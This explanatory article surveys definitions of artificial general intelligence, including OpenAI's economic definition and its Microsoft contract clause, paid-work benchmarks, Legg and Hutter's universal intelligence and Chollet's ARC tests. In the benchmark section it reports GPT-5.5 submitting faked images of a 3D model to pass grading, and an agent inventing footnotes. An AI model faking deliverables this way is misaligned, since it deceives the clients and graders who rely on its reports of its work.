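# What counts as artificial general intelligence, and proposals to split the term into narrower thresholds

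## Where the term came from and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of tasks about as well as people can, or better. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Most people who use the term AGI would accept that definition, but they disagree about what meets it. Some apply the term to the chatbots of 2023, while others think nothing that exists yet qualifies. In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra and said that AGI may have arrived or be close. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

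### Two coinages

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories, or any arms industry that machines could run without people, would start an arms race that would be dangerous for any country to join late. He defined advanced AGI as systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed.

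Gubrud's test was whether such systems could replace people in tasks like running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They did not need to be conscious or work like a brain. He also doubted that they would ever be merely equal to people. A machine with human intelligence would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without each copy needing twenty years of schooling, so reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it. He expected AI to develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

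AI researchers did not notice Gubrud's paper, and the term they use today was coined again independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel (2011) recalled that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001.

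The inventor Ray Kurzweil already used the term "strong AI" for nearly the same thing. Goertzel avoided it partly because its opposite, "weak AI", struck him as an insulting name for something like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for a different idea, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Another attraction of "general intelligence" was that it echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel conceded that "general" was still an awkward word, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

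In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described the term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue. The people who took it up felt that researchers were training computers to master single games and losing sight of broadly capable machines. The book itself contrasted AGI with "narrow AI" programs that play chess, diagnose diseases or drive cars, though its definition also required a degree of self-understanding and self-control.

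Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time and now teaches at the Hertie School in Germany, remembers the term as "a pejorative". She told Scientific American that it arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work towards AGI and everyone else, whose limited aims looked frivolous by comparison. The book's provisional title, "Real AI", gives her some support because it implies that other AI is not real. Later history supports her too, since many of the narrow projects, including game-playing, went on to help advance machine intelligence, as Bryson notes. Goertzel had avoided "strong AI" partly so as not to insult other researchers, but "AGI" seems to have insulted them too, though more mildly.

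### The choices inside a definition

A term for an achievement needs a threshold, unlike a term that only distinguishes one research programme from another. Whoever sets that threshold makes at least six choices, whether or not they state them.

A definition must settle which tasks count. Early tests included physical ones. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and also "grease a car", and the coffee test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make a pot of coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Mitchell writes in Scientific American that physical work dropped out of the common definitions once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. By her account, this left mental tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues,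 in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), exclude motor skills on principle, because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its actuators. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, limits his working definition to intellectual tasks "you can do with a computer", and he admits that this omits most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

A definition must also settle what share of those tasks a system must manage. The timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* includes a 2025 formula from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that requires only "many fields", and a 2016 survey that asked AI experts about machines able to do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. "Most" lies between them but is less precise than it looks, because a share needs a total and tasks do not come in natural units. Splitting bookkeeping into forty tasks and nursing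 into three would change the percentage that the same machine can do. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also objects that the list of tasks never ends, and that a very large collection of narrow skills could come close to satisfying a count without having whatever the count was meant to detect.

"Human-level" also leaves open which humans. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI at roughly the median individual alive today. *A Definition of AGI* uses one well-educated person and rejects the combined knowledge of all such people, a standard it associates with "economy-level" AI. Mollick's standard is most human experts. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The cut-off within that sample still matters, because a system above the median in every mental faculty matches at least half of those people, while one at the 99th percentile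 matches almost all of them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from this variety that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot ground a theoretical definition. That seems right about the bare phrase, but the objection is weaker against a definition that names its sample and cut-off, although someone still has to choose them.

A more radical complaint is that people are a poor model of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use Magnus Carlsen as their example. Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player in history, yet he loses to ordinary chess software, so they argue that he is good at chess only by human standards and that humans are bad at it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected to this line of argument, saying that a brain can in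 principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument is stronger on that point. But if a definition requires only that a system be as broad as a person, the chess example shows at most that "general" is the wrong word for it.

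Cost gets less attention than it should. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, distinguishes a machine that can do what a human mind does at any price from one that can do it for what a human costs. The first could plausibly arrive years before the second and matter much less to the economy, yet people often imagine the two arriving together. A definition should also account for time and tools. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a bug in a minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours, and that people being compared with a machine should have the same tools.

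The remaining two choices are whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them, and how much autonomy it must have, meaning how much it does without human direction. Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions partly by the first choice. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson combined performance and learning. In 2005 he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably, but he wanted developers to get there by building systems that could learn any job. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, included autonomy in his 2024 description of "powerful AI", which could take on a task lasting days or weeks and complete it alone. Many definitions omit any such condition, and it is awkward to test because the same model may answer single questions in one product and work unsupervised in another.

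A hypothetical system, Heron, illustrates how much depends on these questions. Heron has no body. On a list of 1,000 tasks that people do at computers, it beats the median adult on 920 and a typical professional in the relevant field on 450. An hour of its work costs $300. It keeps nothing from one job to the next, and it waits for a person's approval after every step.

| Choice | First definition | Second definition | Heron |
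|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Computer work | Computer work | Meets both |
| What share | More than half | More than half | Depends on the next row |
| Compared with whom | Median adult | Professional in the field | 92% against the first, 45% against the second |
| At what cost | Any | No more than a professional's pay, say $60 an hour | Meets the first only |
| Doing or learning | Doing the tasks now | Also learning a new job and retaining it | Meets the first only |
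| Autonomy | None | A week's work without supervision | Meets the first only |
| **Is it AGI?** | **Yes** | **No** | |

Both definitions are reasonable. The first is close to the median-person standard above, and the second is roughly what an employer would want to know before replacing someone. They count the same tasks and require the same share of them, and people using different definitions can agree on every fact about Heron. The second definition has four stricter conditions, but comparing Heron with professionals instead of median adults is enough to reverse the answer, because 450 is less than half of 1,000.

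### Jaggedness

Heron's scores are uneven, and so are those of real systems. Being far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others is called jaggedness. In *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traces the word to the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 field experiment on office workers. The frontier separates tasks that AI does easily from tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it cannot do. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the same pattern "jagged intelligence". His example was a leading language model that could solve complex mathematics problems but answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Policy analysts, including Helen Toner, have since taken up the idea.

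Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

They cap each z-score, for instance at ±3, so that one extreme score cannot outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all tasks, so a model that is equally good or equally bad at everything scores zero.

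Morris and colleagues' worked example uses two tests. On a demanding American school mathematics contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average, and on a set of visual puzzles it scored 1.02 below. Its index is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above, for an index of 0.91, so it did better on both tests and its performance was more even. Two tasks cannot establish a trend, and they offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. The index also depends on which people the system is compared with, one of the choices from the previous section. The mathematics average comes from people strong enough to enter the contest, whereas the puzzle average does not come from experts. Against ordinary adults, most of whom would solve almost none of the contest problems, the older model's mathematics score would very likely hit the cap of 3, and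 its index would rise to about 2.0.

The choice of definition matters because abilities do not rise together. Suppose that ten abilities count and that each reaches the human level in a different year, the fifth in 2025 and the tenth in 2034. A system would then meet a definition that requires half of the abilities nine years before it met one that requires all of them, even though both definitions use the same abilities and the same people for comparison. By 2034, the early abilities would have had years to improve further. Grace's other point in 2015 was that an AI that finally has all the human skills will be far beyond people in many of them, which supports Gubrud's guess about bypassing human equivalence.

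Judgements about whether AGI has arrived already differ by years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that it had, because language models could do things for which they had no direct training. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of performance are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, still doesn't call these models AGI, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. In November 2026, using expert performance as the standard, Mollick judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He wrote that the remaining gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or hallucinations,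 but that the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

Morris and colleagues suggest treating AGI as a floor, the level a system reaches across all its abilities, with spikes where particular abilities exceed that level. They allow that the spikes may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system would teach itself whatever it lacked. Until then, a system with a middling floor but spikes in areas such as coding or AI research could transform society long before its floor is high enough to meet anyone's definition of AGI.

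## OpenAI's economic definition and its contract with Microsoft

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's definition, it concerns the work a system can take over, not how the system thinks. It has had more practical effect than most definitions because OpenAI made promises based on it and later wrote it into a contract with Microsoft.

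One promise in the charter was to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Keeping that promise requires knowing when AGI is near, which the charter's wording makes hard to tell. OpenAI's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defined AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could be smarter than people and still do little paid work, for instance because it has no hands or costs too much to run.

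### What "most" counts

"Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of what employers pay in wages. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, each made up of ten tasks that take equal time, and a system can do the following:

| Number of jobs | Tasks the system can do in each | Yearly pay per job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 of 10 | $30,000 |
| 50 | 6 of 10 | $60,000 |
| 40 | 5 of 10 | $60,000 |

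The system can do 60% of the tasks (600 of 1,000), but it can take over only 10% of whole jobs (10 of 100). Those ten jobs account for about 5% of all wages. If one assigns each task a tenth of its job's pay, the tasks the system can do account for 58% of wages. The system therefore does most of the work only if one counts tasks rather than whole jobs.

The gap arises because a machine can take over a whole job only when it can do every part of it. If a system had the same independent chance p of being able to do each task, its chance of being able to do a whole ten-task job would be p¹⁰. That is 11% at p = 0.8 and 82% at p = 0.98. To do half of all jobs, the system would need to manage about 93% of tasks. Real tasks are not independent, since a program that can do one piece of bookkeeping can probably do the next, but the number of whole jobs it can do should still stay low for a long time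 and then climb quickly.

Counting whole jobs can also understate how much work AI has taken over. In the example, people still have 400 tasks to do, enough to employ 40 of them full-time. If employers could separate those tasks and combine them into new jobs, they would need 60% fewer workers, although only 10% of the original jobs had disappeared. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd reads OpenAI's definition as requiring that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. That is a reasonable test of whether AI can replace workers, but "almost any" is much stricter than OpenAI's "most".

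The charter has no exception for physical work. If physical work made up 40% of economically valuable work, a system without a body would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the rest. If it made up more than half, no such system could qualify. Todd avoids the problem by setting separate milestones for the ability to do most remote work and the ability to do most work of all kinds, including work that needs robots.

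The list of valuable work also changes as machines improve, and the charter does not specify which year's list applies. In 1800 most people worked on the land. Machines now do most of that work and people have moved to other jobs, but nobody considers farm machinery close to AGI. If the definition refers to whatever people are currently paid to do, every success removes some tasks from the list and leaves the ones that are still hard to automate. A fixed list avoids this, but after a few decades it would describe an economy that no longer exists.

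### Testing AI on paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* is probably the closest thing to a direct test of the charter's definition, at least for work done at a computer. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The projects include architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

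An AI agent receives the written brief and the files the professional worked from, and must produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version. The agent passes if a majority judge that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

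In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in nearly half of the agents' submissions and missing parts in more than a third. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video instead of the required eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The agents did better at making sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

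The results also depend on whether one counts projects passed or money earned. Manus passed 2.5% of projects, but those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed fewer projects than xAI's Grok 4 (1.7% against 2.1%) but would have earned more ($1,180 against $858). These differences may be luck because so few projects passed, but "most economically valuable work" could mean either measure.

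Scores rose quickly over the following year. In July, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The rise came partly from better models and partly from a separate critic agent used in the July tests. It opened the finished files, checked them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sent them back for correction until they passed or the budget ran out. 新智元 reported a spending limit of $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Half the projects had cost $200 or less when a person did them, so an agent that spent its full $150 would save a client little on many of them and nothing on the cheapest. Mazeika and colleagues measure savings separately with "autoflation",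 which is how far the price of the whole set of projects falls if clients use AI only where it succeeds and costs less.

The 41.3% score covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The index omits physical work, client-facing work such as tutoring, and team jobs such as project management, so even a system that scored 100% might do worse than people at much remote work. Most of these omissions probably raise the models' scores, although the index also leaves out back-end programming, which models are good at. The pass mark is a little lower than the charter's, since a tie counts as a pass, whereas the charter requires systems to "outperform" people. But a second freelancer would presumably not match the first on every project, so a system could equal human professionals without scoring 100%.

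In the same month that the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's own benchmark of paid work gave a very different result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) drew its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. It found that the best models were approaching the experts in the quality of their work. A few months later, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts, but that AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

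The two benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the work the AI has to do. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own Remote Labor Index requires agents to complete whole freelance projects, often in formats such as video or 3D models, where agents have trouble checking their own work. In the 100-job example, GDPval is closer to counting tasks. The Remote Labor Index is closer to counting jobs, but it still falls short because a freelance project comes with a complete brief, and much of an ordinary job is working out what needs doing.

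Epoch AI blames benchmark design. Researchers want to run benchmarks quickly and often, so they choose clean tasks with clear end points, although real work is messier. The Remote Labor Index avoids part of this problem by paying people to grade, which is slow and expensive. Its makers tried AI graders in July, and 新智元 reported that these rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a grader could detect this only by opening the 3D model itself.

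Muted economic effects are weaker evidence against GDPval than they might seem, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. The effects would lag even if the test measured ability perfectly. Trying the models on somebody's actual job is more informative. Epoch AI's article describes doing this with three tasks: rebuilding a website for an economic model, writing a newsletter article from supplied data, and copying a finished article from Google Docs to two publishing platforms. The copying takes a person two tedious hours. One agent transferred the main text to the first platform but made up the footnotes.

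The writer gave AI even odds of managing all three tasks, each on its own, by about early 2029, but did not expect to lose the job then, because it would shift towards whatever AI still did badly. If a model became better at preparing podcast questions, for instance, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. In November, Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee.

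### The AGI clause

Researchers can use several versions of "most", but the ambiguity matters more in a contract, because one party may lose money when the condition is met. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the condition behind that phrase through the companies' later announcements. Under that condition, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

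The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This matches the charter's wording, except that the charter says "systems". Read strictly, the contract requires a single program that does all this work, whereas many specialised programs could together satisfy the charter. The contract is as unclear as the charter about tasks, jobs and physical work.

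*Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reported that OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare AGI. After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI itself. OpenAI's charter gives it a primary duty to humanity, and the AGI clause could serve that duty by preventing one investor from controlling AGI. But the clause also let OpenAI escape an expensive obligation by announcing that it had met a vague standard.

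A 2023 agreement reportedly set a profit threshold for AGI. The news outlet The Information reported in December 2024, based on documents that OpenAI had given investors, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. Willison quotes the report, which puts those profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as an addition to the charter's wording, so a system would have to meet both. Ticong instead presents it as a separate trigger that could end Microsoft's access without any declaration. An added condition would protect Microsoft from an early declaration, while a separate trigger would create another way for it to lose access.

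Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of ability. A popular product with modest abilities could earn $100 billion, while a far more capable system might earn little if competitors sold an equally good one for less. The reported wording also still required judgement, because it concerned the ability to generate profits, and somebody would have to decide whether a system could earn the money before it had done so. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect a profitable year until 2029.

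In October 2025, the companies ended the board's sole authority to declare AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The new terms also reduced the consequences of a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI without OpenAI.

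An outside panel was clearly better than letting one party decide alone. But the panel's role was to verify a declaration by OpenAI, so OpenAI still decided when to raise the question, and it still had a financial reason to want the panel to agree. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. If the definition leaves open whether to count tasks or jobs, experts can only choose one of those meanings, and the losing side would have good grounds to object.

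Neither chief executive seemed fond of the term by then. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* recounts that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred a narrower goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but they also put off defining it, saying they would "define what that means" when the time came.

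In February 2026 OpenAI announced new investors, including Amazon, and OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their agreement still held. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they did not describe either one (OpenAI, 2026).

*Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, by Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, reported that Amazon's investment might also depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. Amazon would have to invest its remaining $35 billion within five business days of a certain milestone, which is redacted in the public filings, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". His statement rules out another clause like Microsoft's but is consistent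 with a payment that starts at AGI.

Two months later, the companies removed AGI from the terms they announced. OpenAI (2026) said on 27 April that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to the models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause was dead, as did The Verge. The announcement does not say so outright, but the phrase is hard to read any other way. Dates and a cap now set the limits that had depended on the definition of AGI, and anyone can check them without deciding what AGI is.

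OpenAI has kept the definition in its charter, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that new company principles issued that year gave AGI less emphasis. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra may be AGI. At the time, no payment or licence in the published Microsoft terms depended on whether the model was AGI.

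## Definitions based on learning: Legg and Hutter, and Chollet

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by how much work a system can do, regardless of whether the system learned the work in an afternoon or its developers spent years building in the skill. Some researchers think intelligence lies in that difference, so they define it through learning. The two best-known definitions come from Shane Legg (who suggested the name AGI) and Marcus Hutter, and from François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests. Both definitions are mathematical, but both depend on a choice of which tasks count and for how much, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

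### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed a number of earlier definitions into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward stands in for a goal because a machine, like a dog, may not understand a goal explained in language. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

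The agent's score is its universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. The Σ adds up the results over every computable environment, meaning every one that a computer program could describe.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where this total can't exceed 1.
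- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The environments have to be weighted, because infinitely many of them cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, if an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

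Suppose that only three environments existed, with the invented complexities below. The last three columns show the reward that each agent would expect.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program | Learner without memory | Learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing one button | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
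| Win at chess | 10 bits | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.001** | **0.244** | **0.281** |

The chess program comes last even though it plays perfectly, which is what Legg and Hutter wanted. They also rate Deep Blue low, because it fails to exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. But if the learner with memory also mastered chess, its score would rise by only 0.001. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the full measure also gives little weight to complex environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those below 100 bits almost completely determines the score, so most of what people would call difficult hardly affects it.

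Nobody can compute the score for a real system, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no procedure can find K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and for some of those there is no way to tell whether they will ever finish running. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence to randomness, which mathematicians can define exactly although no set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. A practical test could sample environments by generating random programs. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and they warned that getting from the definition to a practical test was not straightforward.

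The choice of reference machine is a worse problem, because it affects the definition itself. A program's length depends on the machine, or roughly the programming language, it is written for. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a few bits matter. Suppose a second machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits, while the two button games take 10 and 12. No complexity has changed by more than 8 bits, but the chess program now scores 0.25 and the learner with memory about 0.001, which reverses their order.

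Legg and Hutter expected such effects to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical perfect agent, has the highest score on its own reference machine but can score almost zero on another. This happens if the other machine puts nearly all the weight on one environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward. Leike and Hutter regarded such machines as unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory way to define which machines are natural.

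Even after a reference machine is chosen, universal intelligence is a scale with no threshold for AGI. Nobody knows where people would fall on it. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Universal intelligence also takes no account of how an agent got its skill. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could score very well by storing a table of what AIXI would do for a fixed number of initial steps. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to treating this kind of success as evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn it, and can presumably learn other things. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can produce skill by building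 in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data.

His example of the second method is a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with the right response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar one in its table and copies the response. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would be useless at another game until somebody filled a new table. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were not very different. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

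Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over a stated set of tasks, which Chollet calls its scope. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. The other terms again use Kolmogorov complexity, and Chollet measures each as a share of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part of that program present in the system before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the program not explained by the system's starting state together with the simplest program that handles its training examples. The full formula also averages over the courses of training a system might have.

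Here are three systems that reach the same skill at a task with a value of 1. The numbers are invented.

| System | Skill | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow learner with data on almost every situation | 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Fast learner with a few examples | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

A test of skill would rank all three equally. The hand-written program scores zero on intelligence because its programmer did all the work. The slow learner's experience exceeds 1 because Chollet counts the same information again each time a learner fails to absorb it. Its large training set also counts against it because the test then contains almost nothing new.

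Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information, and does not include computing power. Legg and Hutter had argued against judging intelligence by the resources it uses, since a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person merely because its brain was smaller. Under Chollet's formula, the rat would be more intelligent only if it also needed less teaching.

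Chollet did not present this as the only correct definition, and it misses part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, grants that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Employers may not care about learning efficiency either. A system whose skills all came from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data could do most economically valuable work, and so meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, while scoring close to zero on Chollet's measure. However, it would struggle when the work changed.

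### From puzzles to unfamiliar games

Chollet's formula is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, so he built a test intended to keep its terms constant. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern or moving a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker has three attempts to work out the rule and draw the answer for a new grid.

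The puzzles avoid language and rely only on knowledge that some psychologists think people are born with, such as an understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and the ability to count small numbers. This is meant to give people and machines the same prior knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits experience, and developers do not see the private puzzles.

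In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes AI systems' progress on Chollet's puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely helped. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. In March 2025, the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose harder puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30.

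By then developers had a new way to train skill into a model. They could have it generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct number codes for ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This strongly suggests the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that training.

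ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small game worlds, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, can press a few keys or select a cell, and receives no instructions. It has to explore, work out the rules, discover what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game gets harder level by level, and the private games are deliberately different from the public ones.

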